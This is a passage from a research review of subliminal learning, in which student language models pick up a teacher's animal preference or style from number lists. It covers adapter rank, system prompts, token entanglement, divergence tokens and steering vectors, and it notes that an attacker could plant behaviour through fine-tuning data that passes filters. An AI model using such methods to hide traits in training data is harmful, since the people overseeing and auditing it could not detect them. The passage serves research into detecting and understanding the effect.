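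Feng and colleagues suggest that low ranks, penalties and larger training sets all favour simple solutions, and that a preference for an animal is one. A student that memorises lists must store something new for each one, while a general shift towards the teacher's habits takes the same amount of storage however many lists there are. In support, they trained students on the same 10,000 lists up to 40 times. The preference rose slowly, but at the higher ranks it stayed well below the level reached after two passes over 25,800 different lists.

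The results of the repetition experiment could also be explained by how accurately the lists reflect the teacher's number frequencies. A set of 500,000 lists reflects them about seven times as accurately as a set of 10,000, and repeating the same lists adds no accuracy. The penalty results are better evidence for the simplicity account because the number of lists stayed the same in those experiments.

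Amjith and colleagues also found that rank made little difference with their 100,000 lists, using 12 students at each of ranks 8, 64 and 256. At rank 8, the average log-probability of the answer matching the teacher's trait rose by 3.87, which multiplies the probability by about 48. At rank 256 it rose by 3.42 (a factor of about 31), with an increase in every student. This measure differs from the target rates in the Chicago table because a log-probability can rise a long way before sampled answers change.

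An inverted U may still occur for more complicated traits. Feng and colleagues repeated an experiment in which the teacher answers in French only when a question contains a woman's name. Students learned this habit most strongly at ranks 3 to 8 and less strongly at ranks 1 and 2. The group thinks a conditional habit like this needs several directions, while a favourite animal needs only one or two. They tested only one such teacher, whose own adapter had rank 8, so the best rank for students could instead depend on the teacher's rank.

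### Changing the system prompt

Qwen's software places a default system prompt before each conversation: "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." In the usual experiment, this prompt comes before the number requests in the student's training and before the questions about animals at test time. Nief and colleagues changed the test-time prompt, emptying it or replacing it with a version that names ChatGPT and OpenAI. The table shows the results for students trained with the default prompt, at the best adapter rank for each animal.

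| Teacher's favourite and adapter rank | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, rank 8 | 39.0% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Eagle, rank 128 | 71.9% | 7.9% | 11.7% |
| Owl, rank 64 | 21.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Wolf, rank 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |

The share of answers naming owls fell back to about 1%, roughly the untrained rate. The ChatGPT prompt seems to make Qwen more likely to name wolves, whatever training came before. Wolves were named in 19.9% of answers under that prompt, more than twice the 8.9% baseline, but students trained with an empty prompt also named them in 15.5% to 19.1% of answers when tested with it, and the rate hardly varied with rank. Wolves therefore probably kept none of their gain from training. The paper lists one baseline per animal, but each test prompt needs a separate one.

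A tester who uses a different system prompt from the one in training could completely miss a preference that appears in over 70% of answers under the original prompt.

But using the same prompt in training and testing is not enough to produce transfer. The next table gives the highest target rate across all ranks when the two prompts matched.

| System prompt in training and testing | Cat | Eagle | Owl | Wolf |
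|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen default | 39.0% | 71.9% | 21.4% | 50.4% |
| The same text naming ChatGPT and OpenAI | 1.3% | 12.6% | 1.5% | 97.9% |
| The same text naming Claude and Anthropic | 2.6% | 14.9% | 41.9% | 75.8% |
| Empty | 2.9% | 10.9% | 1.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are helpful." | 1.8% | 11.3% | 3.2% | 13.4% |
| Three sentences of nonsense | 3.7% | 46.2% | 22.0% | 10.8% |

With a matched ChatGPT prompt, wolves reached 97.9% while cats stayed under 2%. Nief and colleagues observe that prompts naming an entity, such as Qwen or Claude, generally work better than prompts without one. Their wolf results fit this pattern, but their eagle and owl results don't. The nonsense prompt, which begins "The ceiling fan rotates counterclockwise on Tuesdays", gave eagles 46.2%, about three times their rate with the Claude prompt. For owls, it did slightly better than the Qwen default. Naming an entity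 may help with some animals, but the experiments don't show how to predict which prompt will work best for a given animal.

The match also does not have to be exact. The group trained students with the default text as the system prompt, then tested them with the same text at the start of the user's message. The rate for owls reached 57.9%, more than double its highest value when the text stayed in the system prompt.

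The prompt also changes the effect of rank. With the Claude prompt, rank-1 students of wolf-loving teachers named wolves in 38.9% of answers, compared with 1.2% with the Qwen prompt. In the owl test with the moved text, rank-1 students named owls in 33.7% of answers. These students trained at the same learning rate as the others, so the failure of low ranks in the main experiment depended on the prompt as well as the learning rate.

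*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* provides independent evidence that the prompt matters. In that paper, meaningless tokens produced transfer, and they don't name an entity either.

### Switching the adapter on at one word

To find out where in the text the adapter does its work, the Chicago group switched it on and off while the student was answering. In an ordinary student, the adapter acts on every token. The researchers gave each token position t a switch mₜ, so that an adapted matrix computes

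W₀xₜ + mₜBAxₜ

where xₜ is the activation at that position. A switch value of 1 leaves the adapter on, and 0 restores the reference model's calculation for that token alone.

They first turned the adapter on only at the tokens of the word "Qwen" in the default system prompt. Most of the preference for cats and eagles returned, even though the student's question and answer passed through the reference model's original weights. With the adapter on everywhere except "Qwen", little of the preference remained. Applying the adapter only to the feed-forward layers in the first half of the network, again only at the "Qwen" tokens, was also enough to bring the preference back.

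Attention lets each token use the activations of earlier tokens, so a change at one word can affect an answer many tokens later. Tokens cannot use the activations of later ones, so the activations at "Qwen" depend only on that word and the few tokens before it, which are the same whether the user goes on to request numbers or ask about animals. What the adapter adds there is therefore the same in both cases. If training adjusts that addition to make the teacher's numbers more likely, the adjustment will also be present when someone asks for a favourite animal.

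This also explains why a new system prompt can remove the effect. Replacing "Qwen" with "ChatGPT" gives the adapter activations that didn't occur in training, so its output may not resemble what it learned to add.

The group then tried to produce the preference in a model with no adapter. They recorded the outputs of the early feed-forward layers in a student running with the Qwen prompt and inserted them into the reference model while it ran with the ChatGPT prompt. This produced the preference at many token positions, not only at the name. It failed at the last token before the answer, which suggests the signal has to pass through attention first. The word "Qwen" thus seems to trigger the signal, but other tokens can carry it.

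In students trained with an empty system prompt, which contains no such word, the effect was concentrated in the formatting tokens that mark where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. Training and testing without those tokens eliminated the effect, even when the default text came before the numbers.

The Stanford group's experiment with the embedding matrix also supports this account. The matrix has one row for each token, and training can change a row only if its token appears in the training data. Most of the words in a question about animals don't appear in number requests, so most of their rows don't change. The preference must therefore come mainly through tokens that both kinds of conversation share, such as those in the system prompt and the formatting.

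Nief and colleagues caution that different parts of the adapter might interfere with each other, so the weak result of the reversed test, with the adapter on everywhere except "Qwen", doesn't rule out that a smaller combination of other positions could produce the preference. They also leave open why errors in predicting digits should push these particular weights towards a preference for cats.

### Luck in the number lists

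Most of the variation in the Chicago group's Qwen results came from the dataset seed, which determines the lists the teacher writes, rather than the training seed. Two students trained on the same lists therefore tend to be more alike than two trained on different lists from the same teacher.

The error bars of van der Weijden and colleagues, which cover only the training seed, therefore leave out the larger source of chance. Suppose, for illustration, that the dataset seed accounts for 80% of the variance of a single student's result and the training seed for 20%. Setting the total variance to 1, the standard errors are:

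| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Five students on one dataset, counting only training variation | √(0.2/5) = 0.20 |
| Five students on one dataset, counting both sources | √(0.8 + 0.2/5) = 0.92 |
| Six students on six datasets | √(1/6) = 0.41 |

Based on these figures, the Zurich intervals would need to be about 4.6 times as wide to cover the results that a repetition with fresh lists might produce. The Chicago design is more than twice as precise with only one extra student. Its shaded bands are still somewhat too narrow because they extend 1.96 standard errors either way, while a 95% confidence interval based on six runs should extend about 2.57.

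The problem mainly affects claims about individual animals. The Zurich group's slightly larger effect for eagles than in the original study could easily be due to chance differences between sets of lists. The fall in answers naming dogs and elephants is more reliable, because Yanagisawa and colleagues also found it using their own lists. Ministral's lack of transfer is also unlikely to be due to chance, since it held across many teachers, each with a separate dataset.

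The best way to sample the teacher's numbers also depends on the animal. Cat preferences transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most probable token, while eagle preferences transferred best when it sampled at a higher temperature. Nief and colleagues suspect that this depends on how confident the teacher is at the positions where its preference changes the next digit. They suggest this may also explain why the best rank differs between animals, but they did not test the idea.

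### Whether the effect is an artifact

The Chicago title is too strong if "artifact" has its usual meaning of a result that comes from one method and would vanish under another. Without an adapter, full fine-tuning transfers the preference when the student has enough lists, and so does training the embedding matrix alone. The training method can still determine whether the effect is visible, because at around 10,000 lists a low-rank adapter can acquire a preference that full fine-tuning barely transfers.

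Another weakness is that the measurements behind the inverted U use only the untrained model as a baseline, not a student trained on neutral numbers. Li and colleagues made that comparison for cats on the same Qwen model. The rate was 3.1% for the untrained model, 2.9% for the neutral-number student and 91.1% for the cat teacher's student, so the cat effect clearly doesn't come from number training in general. But this control can't measure drift from unfamiliar numbers or show how drift varies with rank. Cats at rank 128 and wolves at rank 2 both fell well below their untrained rates, so drift may explain part of the curve's shape at both ends.

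Scoring by word search adds to the uncertainty. The search misses "wolverine", and it doesn't count bees as a match for students of dragonfly-loving teachers, though the group notes that these students often like bees. Feng and colleagues add that many students that answer "Qwen" still mention their teacher's animal in replies to everyday requests. If "Qwen" answers are more common at some ranks than others, the target rate could peak where students most often give a valid answer rather than where their preference is strongest.

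The strongest original results also cannot be counted for or against the Chicago claim, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the owl student had an adapter. Its result would contradict the claim if the student was fully fine-tuned on about 10,000 lists. If it had an adapter, the result would be consistent with the claim but would not show that the adapter was necessary.

Nief and colleagues can fairly reply that their conditions were ordinary, since their learning rate, training length and number of lists resemble those of other studies. A million number lists is a hundred times as many as they used. They acknowledged that they had run only a fraction of the possible combinations and expected others to find more. Their evidence that the effect depends on the system prompt doesn't rely on the inverted U, and the later work on learning rates doesn't undermine it.

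Although they chose the word "artifact", they warn that an attacker could use subliminal learning to plant a behaviour through training data. They point out that LoRA is common in the fine-tuning services that companies sell to customers. A customer of such a service may not be able to choose the adapter's rank or the learning rate. The Carnegie Mellon results strengthen that warning, because low-rank adapters need the fewest lists to pick up a preference.

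## Experiments on which numbers carry the preference

The Chicago and Carnegie Mellon groups varied how the student trains, while other researchers have studied which numbers in the lists change the student's answers. An early proposal came from Zur, Loftus and colleagues at Northeastern University and three other institutions, in the 2025 blog post *It's Owl in the Numbers*. They proposed that some number tokens become linked to animal tokens, so that making one more likely also makes the other more likely. They call this token entanglement, and their main example links "owl" to "087". They later presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop as *Token Entanglement in Subliminal Learning*.

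In the proposed process, the owl prompt makes the teacher more likely to output "owl", even while it is writing numbers. This also raises the probability of 087, so 087 appears more often in the lists. A student that learns to write 087 more often then becomes more likely to output "owl".

### How two tokens can become linked

In its last step, a language model turns an internal vector h, the hidden state, into a logit for every token. Each token i has a fixed output vector uᵢ, and its logit is the inner product

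zᵢ = uᵢ · h

If the output vectors for "owl" and "087" point in similar directions, moving h towards one also raises the logit of the other. Perpendicular vectors would avoid this, but a d-dimensional space has room for at most d of them. Models have tens of thousands of tokens or more but hidden states of only a few thousand numbers, so the output vectors can't all be perpendicular. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck.

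An invented model with four tokens and a hidden state h of two numbers shows the effect. When h is (0, 0), every logit is zero, so each token has a probability of 25%.

| Token | Output vector | h moved towards "owl", to (2, 0) | h moved towards "087", to (1.6, 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| owl | (1, 0) | 54% | 30% |
| cat | (0, 1) | 7% | 20% |
| 087 | (0.8, 0.6) | 36% | 44% |
| 412 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 2% | 6% |

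Moving h towards "owl" raises the probability of "087" from 25% to 36%, and moving it towards "087" raises the probability of "owl" from 25% to 30%. Each raises the other because the inner product of two vectors is the same in either order.

The bottleneck makes some overlap unavoidable, but the overlap need not be strong. The vectors for "owl" and "087" in this example have a cosine of 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). In a space of 4,000 dimensions, the cosine of two random vectors is typically about 1/√4,000, or 0.016, positive or negative. A strong link would therefore have to come from where training placed the two vectors, not just from a shortage of dimensions.

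### Prompting with a number instead of training on it

To find an animal's entangled number, Zur and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B to love the animal and asked for its favourite animal. Of all the numbers the model could have given as an answer, they picked the one with the highest probability, which for owls was 087.

They tested the link without any training by telling the unmodified model to love the number 087 and asking for its favourite animal. "Owl" went from a probability of 1% to being one of the five most likely tokens, though the post doesn't give its new probability. The effect was much clearer for cats, whose probability rose from 1% to 90% when the prompt named the number 23.

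This method worked for 12 of 18 animals. Zur and colleagues count seven of the same 18 for which the preference passed to students in the original Qwen experiment. Nief and colleagues list only four, so the count probably depends on how large a rise qualifies as a success. Both tests worked for bears, cats and penguins, and both failed for bulls, dogs and lions. Zur and colleagues take this overlap as a sign that entanglement causes both effects.

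The overlap is weak evidence. Even if all seven animals whose preference passed to students were among the 12 for which prompting worked, chance alone would produce that match about one time in 40. For at least five animals, prompting with a number worked but the preference did not pass to students, so a link that works in a prompt is not enough for transfer. The two tests also use the number differently, because the model reads 087 in the prompt but the student learns to write it in training. The output vectors directly link only tokens that a model might write.

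Qwen2.5's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so the main example, "087", should be three tokens in that model, although the post describes it as one. It is a single token in the Llama 3.1 models that Velmurugan (2026) used to test the idea on a larger scale in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*.

Velmurugan, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, paired 18 animals with all 1,110 strings of one to three digits. He tested whether numbers with output vectors closer to an animal's were also better at making the model name that animal when included in the prompt. The average correlation was 0.19 in the 8-billion-weight Llama model and 0.11 in the 70-billion-weight one. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in effect between numbers.

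He also measured the correlation between how strongly an animal prompt favoured each number and how strongly that number favoured the animal. It was about 0.1 in both Llama models and −0.05 in two small Qwen3 models that write numbers digit by digit. The Qwen correlation was positive only when he averaged the score over a number's digits and mixed numbers of different lengths, and this positive correlation disappeared when he compared numbers of the same length.

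The results suggest that overlapping output vectors have only a minor influence on most numbers, though averages over a thousand numbers could hide a few strong pairs, such as 23 and cats, which matter most to Zur and colleagues. Velmurugan trained no students himself, but he compared his measures with another group's results for 16 animals. Preferences for animals whose output vectors better predicted the effect of number prompts also tended to pass to students more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.56. This correlation fell short of the significance threshold he had set, and the other group had trained only one student per animal.

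### Entangled numbers in the teachers' lists

Zur and colleagues also searched the original Qwen lists for the entangled numbers. For each animal, they divided the frequency of its entangled numbers in its own teacher's lists by their frequency in the other teachers' lists. For most animals, the numbers were more common in the lists from that animal's teacher, and the difference was often large enough to identify which animal a teacher preferred. The method failed for some animals, including elephants, and the group notes that transfer to students was also limited for these animals.

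This is consistent with the AUC of 0.53 that van der Weijden and colleagues obtained, because their classifier classified one list at a time and small biases add up over a whole dataset. The counts support the second step of the proposal, in which a preference for an animal makes certain numbers more frequent. They can't show that those numbers, rather than other changes in the lists, affect the student.

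One of the original experiments suggests that particular numbers such as 087 are not the main cause. Hadley and Gultepe report that Cloud's team destroyed the signal by shuffling the numbers in the replies. Shuffling leaves the count of every number unchanged, so if a student preferred owls simply because 087 was common, it should still prefer them after training on shuffled lists. The order of the numbers, or their relation to the prompt, must matter too. The Zurich group also found that transfer mostly grew stronger with single-digit numbers, so it doesn't require a particular three-digit number.

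Zur and colleagues also tried to block the effect. They reasoned that entangled numbers are usually improbable, so a teacher that never writes improbable tokens should leave most of them out. When they restricted an owl teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano to tokens with a probability above 5%, the success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%. If the original 12% baseline applies here, the restriction removed a little over half of the effect, measured in log-odds. They conclude that improbable tokens contribute to the effect but don't fully explain it. The restriction also changes many other features of the lists, so even this contribution may have nothing to do with entanglement.

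The 60% comes from GPT-4.1 nano and matches the headline figure for the original owl result, which makes it more likely that the original result came from that model too.

### Positions where teachers disagree

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues tested entanglement more directly in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, a preprint of September 2025. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that their students still picked up the preference when trained only on tokens that were not entangled with the animal. Hadley and Gultepe add that the transfer did not depend on the teacher sampling its tokens at random. A teacher that always writes its most probable token would leave out a number like 087 wherever another number was more likely. Nief and colleagues independently found that cat preferences transferred best from such teachers.

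Schrodi's group traced the effect instead to divergence tokens, the positions in a list where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens. In an invented example, the owl teacher continues a sequence with 519, 862, 304, 755. A researcher gives teachers with other animal preferences the same text up to each number and records which number each teacher predicts as most likely.

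| Number in the owl teacher's list | Owl teacher predicts | Cat teacher predicts | Eagle teacher predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 519 | 519 | 519 | 519 |
| 862 | 862 | 862 | 862 |
| 304 | 304 | **318** | 304 |
| 755 | 755 | 755 | 755 |

The divergence token is 304. In the last row, every teacher is given 304 as the previous number, even the cat teacher, which would have written 318. One disagreement therefore doesn't make all the later numbers count as divergent. In a model that writes single digits, the 0 could be the only divergence token in 304, because all three teachers begin with 3 and might all predict 4 after "30".

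A researcher can test whether these positions matter by masking them from the loss (leaving them out of the training objective). If 304 is masked, the student still gets it as input when predicting 755, but isn't trained to produce it.

Later papers report that masking the divergence tokens reduced transfer, but they differ on how much. Nief and colleagues write that masking "eliminates the effect", while Amjith and colleagues write that it "mostly removes" transfer. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that masking weakens transfer, and that training on the divergence tokens alone preserved it. Some transfer might well survive masking, because teachers can agree on the most likely number and still give it different probabilities. If the owl teacher writes 862 with a probability of 60% and the cat teacher with 45%, the difference will show up over enough lists, even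 though 862 is not a divergence token.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* also measures how much the effect of owl prompts on token probabilities is concentrated in a few tokens. For each token in 7,288 sequences from owl-preferring Qwen teachers, the researchers compared its probability under owl prompts with its probability under neutral ones. On average, the five tokens with the largest differences accounted for 67% of the total difference in their sequence. That share would show strong concentration in a sequence of 50 tokens but not in one of ten, where the five largest differences always make up at least half the total.

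These experiments identify where the lists carry information about the teacher's favourite. Such positions matter, as expected, because a student could not tell an owl teacher from a cat teacher where both write the same thing with the same probability. The experiments do not explain why learning to write 304 instead of 318 should make a student name owls.

### What remains of the entanglement account

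Together, the experiments show that the strongest form of the token entanglement hypothesis is wrong. The preference can pass without the numbers that should carry it under this hypothesis, and shuffling the lists removes those numbers' effect. A weaker form is harder to exclude because entanglement is a matter of degree. Removing the most strongly entangled numbers leaves many weakly entangled ones, whose effects could add up over thousands of lists.

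Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, trained students on the teacher's probabilities instead of sampled text. He found that a preference for a word passed through tokens with output vectors similar to that word's, even when he removed the word itself from the loss.

*Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025) supports the general idea that interference between concepts causes subliminal learning. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. In two toy models, suppressing superposition suppressed subliminal learning. But features can overlap in any layer, so this result doesn't specifically favour links between output tokens. In a mechanistic study posted online as *was it owl a dream 1*, the animal's logit rose from layer to layer while the logits of its supposedly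 entangled numbers stayed flat. Closely aligned output vectors should have made these logits rise together, and the author came to doubt that entanglement causes subliminal learning.

Another objection is that the student's preference depends on the meaning of the question, which a fixed link between two tokens does not explain. If learning the numbers only made "cat" a more likely output, the student should say "cat" more often whenever a question calls for an animal. For example, suppose a model answers "cat" 3% of the time, whether asked for its favourite or least favourite animal. Adding 4 to the logit of "cat" would raise both rates to about 63%. However, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that a student that prefers cats never answers "cat" when asked for its least favourite animal.

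This objection is strong, but some evidence complicates it. Amjith and colleagues found that students of cat-hating teachers can name cats as an animal they love, so a student's preference does not always match its teacher's attitude. The Chicago experiments also challenge the fixed link, because a new system prompt can remove most of the student's preference without changing the output vectors.

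### Changing a favourite with random numbers

Long and Paulo reported in a November 2026 note that they had changed models' favourite animals without any teacher. Most of their detailed results come from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that represents each number of up to three digits as a single token.

The researchers began with 19,990 requests to continue a sequence and filled the replies with whole numbers from 0 to 999, each equally likely. No model chose these numbers, so they contained no preference. The researchers trained a student for one epoch on all of these replies. They then used this student to estimate whether training on each number in each reply would make the student more or less likely to name a particular animal.

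The estimate relies on gradients. Let ℓₜ be the loss on number t, which falls as the student becomes more likely to write that number. Let q be the gradient of the loss for naming elephants in answer to 50 questions about favourite animals, minus the average of the same gradient for 16 other animals. (The researchers first scale each animal's gradient to length 1.) A small training step on number t changes the weights by −η∇ℓₜ, where η is the learning rate, so it changes the loss for elephants relative to other animals by about

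−η q · ∇ℓₜ

Long and Paulo call the inner product q · ∇ℓₜ the token's influence. Training on the number favours elephants if the influence is positive and works against them if it is negative. Subtracting the other animals' gradients prevents numbers that make every animal more likely from scoring high for elephants.

Finally, they trained a new student on the same replies, starting again from the original model, but masked the 27% of numbers with the most negative scores. Suppose, for example, that four numbers have scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3. Training on all four gives a total of zero. Masking the −3 raises the total to 3 in favour of elephants without adding any data.

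The table shows some of the larger effects. Each trained rate is an average over five students, and each student answered 200 questions.

| Target animal | Untrained model | After masking the numbers that work against it | Log-odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 17% | 80% | 3.0 |
| Cat | 2% | 54% | 4.1 |
| Lion | 13% | 47% | 1.8 |
| Wolf | 4% | 45% | 3.0 |

Several of these log-odds ratios are larger than the ratio of about 2.4 in the original owl experiment, though the models differ. The method's effect varied across the 17 animals. Snakes, dragons and orangutans reached only about 6% to 8%, and the rate for polar bears barely changed. Masking the numbers that favoured an animal reduced its rate to about zero.

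Masking also leaves the student with fewer numbers to learn from, which might be enough to change its favourite animal. To test this, the researchers trained other students with the same share of numbers masked at random. These students named elephants in 18% to 21% of answers, almost the same as the untrained model. The effect must therefore come from which numbers the researchers masked, not how many.

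The Chicago group found that results depend heavily on which lists the teacher happens to write. The random-masking control also selects numbers by chance, but it hardly changed the average rate in Llama-3.2-1B. Chance differences between sets of random numbers therefore seem too weak to produce a large preference in this model, although an average over five students could hide some variation.

### How many numbers matter

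The effect did not depend on a small set of numbers. Masking the 1% that worked most strongly against elephants raised the elephant rate to only 22%. Masking 10% raised it to 50%, and masking half raised it to 92%. Masking 90%, which left only the numbers most favourable to elephants, still gave a rate of 83%.

To check whether they had found something like divergence tokens, Long and Paulo ranked the numbers by influence, divided them into ten equal groups and masked one group at a time. The elephant rate rose steadily from 1% when they masked the most favourable group to 50% when they masked the least favourable. Masking the extreme groups changed the rate most, but masking those nearer the middle also had an effect.

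This is consistent with the results on divergence tokens, because a teacher's preference may change its predictions at only a few positions, while every number in a random list has some influence on the student. It also makes the weaker form of entanglement more plausible, since many small links between numbers and animals could remain after the strongest are removed.

The influence scores also depended on the weights used to calculate them. When the researchers scored the numbers with the untrained model instead of the trained student, masking those that worked against elephants raised the elephant rate only to between 25% and 28%. Like the first-order argument for shared weights, such scores are reliable only for small changes to the weights. Masking the 27% of numbers that most favoured elephants, according to the untrained model's scores, still reduced the rate to 3%. The note does not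 explain this difference.

The most useful numbers varied between models, and even with the random seed or the order of the training text, so no one could make a single list of elephant numbers for every model and filter datasets by removing them. The method also worked best on models that store a multi-digit number as one token, so it may explain less about Qwen, which splits numbers into digits and is the source of much of the evidence on subliminal learning.

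Long and Paulo expect their preliminary results to hold up, but they haven't explored every possibility and are unsure why the method works.

### Whether the lists contain a hidden message

The random-number experiment shows that a student can acquire a strong preference without a sender, although press accounts often describe subliminal learning as a message that one model hides in its data for another. The student's weights already link numbers to animals, and training on a suitable selection of numbers is enough to bring out a preference.

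The researchers did, however, supply information about elephants when they chose which numbers to mask, because they used scores calculated from questions about elephants. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* mentions a similar result by Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026), who gave a student a bias that was absent from the full training data by training it on a selected subset.

A teacher may make a similar selection without any calculation, because its preference prompt makes some numbers more frequent and others less so. If the more frequent numbers happen to push the student towards owls, the student will come to prefer owls. On this reading, the lists contain information about the teacher's favourite, but their effect depends on the student having nearly the same accidental links as the teacher.

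Long and Paulo's results show that such a process is possible, but not that it occurs in ordinary subliminal learning. They chose numbers for their effect on the answer, whereas nobody selects a prompted teacher's numbers this way, and the prompt may change them in ways that don't increase a preference for owls. Researchers could test whether the two effects are connected by calculating influence scores for number lists from an owl teacher and a neutral teacher built on the same model. If the owl teacher's lists scored higher for owls, and the difference in scores predicted which animal preferences pass to students, the two effects would probably have the same cause.

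## The steering-vector experiments on how the student changes

The choice of numbers affects which animal a student comes to prefer. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (June 2026), Camila Blank, Agam Bhatia and three colleagues proposed an explanation of what changes inside the student. They argue that a preference prompt acts much like a steering vector, and that a student trained on the teacher's lists learns to add nearly the same vector to its own activations.

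Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, with rank-8 adapters and 10,000 lists per teacher. They filtered the lists more strictly than earlier groups had. After checking the format, they asked another language model to reject any list with a number it could connect with cats, such as 9 for a cat's nine lives or the character codes that spell "cat". Qwen students of the cat teacher still named cats in 67.7% of answers on average, compared with 2.0% for the untrained model. So the preference can probably pass to the student without associations like the one between 121 and a snowy owl, at least those a language model can recognise.

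Some of the teachers had a manner of speaking, such as a pirate's, instead of a favourite animal. When Blank and colleagues asked a student of the pirate teacher to describe itself, it answered as Captain Jack of the Black Pearl. A student of a teacher with a preference for haiku answered questions about rivers and gardens in short verses. The researchers selected these examples, but a student could not have produced them if it had only become more likely to output one word.

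### The teacher vector and the student vector

For each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it. A steering vector is another list of numbers added to the stream.

Let h₀ be the reference model's residual stream at a given layer and h₁ the trained student's. Let x be a number request, s the preference prompt and n a neutral prompt. The teacher vector is

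v = average over x of [h₀(s, x) − h₀(n, x)]

and the student vector is

w = average over x of [h₁(n, x) − h₀(n, x)]

The first is the average shift that the preference prompt causes in an unchanged model. The second is the average shift that training causes when both models have the neutral prompt. For the comparison, the researchers measured both at the formatting token that opens the model's reply. They used the cosine similarity

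cos(v, w) = v · w / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

which they calculated at each layer and then averaged.

The similarity rose steadily during training for every trait they tested. It stayed at about 0.1 in the control, a student trained on neutral numbers. As in the Zurich experiments, that control can't rule out that drift from unfamiliar numbers also moved a student partly in the direction of v.

To address this objection, Blank and colleagues made a second comparison, in which they subtracted the average of all the teacher vectors from each teacher vector and did the same with the student vectors. This removes whatever the traits have in common, including any general effect of unfamiliar numbers. Each student vector still closely matched its own teacher's, while its similarity to other teachers' vectors was typically near zero. This is the same kind of check as the confusion matrix for tree preferences,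 but on activations instead of answers.

Cosine similarity ignores length. The vectors (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) have a similarity of 1, although the second is a tenth as long as the first. A high value shows that the student moved in the teacher's direction, but not that it moved far enough to change its answers.

### Adding and removing the vectors

To find out whether the vectors cause the preference, the researchers intervened both when the teacher wrote the lists and when the student answered questions. At each stage, one test added a vector and another removed it. The researchers also repeated the tests with a teacher they had fine-tuned to prefer cats, using 400 questions and answers. Its students named cats in 19.2% of answers after nine passes over the data.

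| Intervention | Result with a prompted teacher | Result with a fine-tuned teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Add v to the reference model while it writes the lists, with no preference prompt | Students show the trait significantly more often than the reference model | Students acquire 50% of the preference |
| Remove v from the teacher while it writes the lists | Almost no transfer | No transfer |
| Add w to the reference model while it answers | The trait appears significantly more often | 58% of the preference appears |
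| Remove the change along w from the student while it answers | Over half of the effect disappears | Over 80% of the preference disappears |

The last test needs some care, because deleting everything along w would also remove activity that was there before training. Blank and colleagues instead replaced the student's component along w with the reference model's. If ŵ is w scaled to length 1, the new activation is

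h₁ + [(h₀ − h₁) · ŵ] ŵ

Suppose ŵ is (1, 0), the reference model's activation is (2, 5) and the student's is (6, 7). The replacement gives (2, 7), which undoes the change that training made along w and keeps the other change.

The clearest result is that removing the teacher vector stops the teacher's number lists from transferring the preference, even though the teacher still has its preference prompt. The evidence is less complete for the student, where up to half of the effect survives removal in the main Qwen experiment. The student must therefore also have changed in ways that this single average direction does not capture. With other combinations of adapter rank and α, the same kind of removal eliminated nearly all of the effect.

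The results of the tests that add a vector depend on how strongly and where the researchers add it, which they chose separately for each experiment. For Qwen's lists, they added the teacher vector at three times its natural length. For Qwen's answers, they added 0.6 times the student vector at every layer. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and its residual stream is a running total, so these additions could build up to nearly 17 times the vector if the layers did nothing to counteract them. The tests therefore show that the direction can produce the preference, but not that the student's own shift along it is large enough to account for the behaviour.

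A test on the lists themselves better shows how much of the prompt's effect the vector captures. The researchers measured the reference model's average loss per token on the cat teacher's numbers, where a lower loss means better prediction. The loss was 0.727 without the cat prompt and about 0.586 with it. Adding half the teacher vector, without the prompt, lowered the loss to 0.682, a reduction about 32% as large as the prompt's. Since removing the vector from the teacher prevented almost all of the transfer, much of the prompt's effect on the numbers may have no bearing on the student's preference.

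### How training on numbers could produce the vector

The first-order argument for shared weights did not fit a prompted teacher, because prompting doesn't change the teacher's weights. If the prompt adds a vector v to the activations, the same algebra applies, with v replacing the teacher's weight shift and derivatives taken with respect to the activations. If the student could adjust its activations directly, its first step would not go against v. To look for this signal in real gradients, Blank and colleagues averaged the gradient at the start of the reply over 1,024 prompts, once with the cat teacher's numbers and once with neutral ones. The difference between the two averages was slightly but consistently aligned with v.

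Although training changes weights rather than activations, a very small adapter can learn to add a fixed vector. A rank-1 adapter always shifts a matrix's output along the same line, so it adds about the same vector every time if the size and sign of the shift barely vary between conversations. They barely vary at the word "Qwen" in the default system prompt, so the Chicago finding that the adapter has most of its effect there fits the steering-vector account well.

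Feng and colleagues provide more evidence that a few directions are enough. When they kept only the largest direction of the weight change in each matrix of a rank-8 owl student, the student named owls in 99% of answers, compared with 100% for the whole adapter. A fully fine-tuned student trained on a million lists spread its changes over far more directions. Keeping only the largest direction in each matrix of this student gave just 2%, but 52% when the researchers enlarged it to the size of the whole change. The top eight directions, enlarged the same way, gave 86%, the same as the complete student.

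Blank and colleagues also tested whether students learn vectors unrelated to a preference. They replaced the teacher's prompt with a steering vector and generated 100,000 lists for each vector. Some vectors were random, and others came from pairs of prompts with and without a style such as Shakespearean English. Students learned to imitate the teacher's vector in every case, but their writing style changed only when the vector clearly affected the reference model's writing. A student can therefore learn a change in its teacher's activations without showing any trait that a questionnaire would detect.

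To make the effect stronger, Morgulis and Hewitt bias the teacher with a vector instead of a system prompt in *Subliminal Steering*. They train the vector to make a set of target answers as likely as possible.

### Predicting which animals transfer

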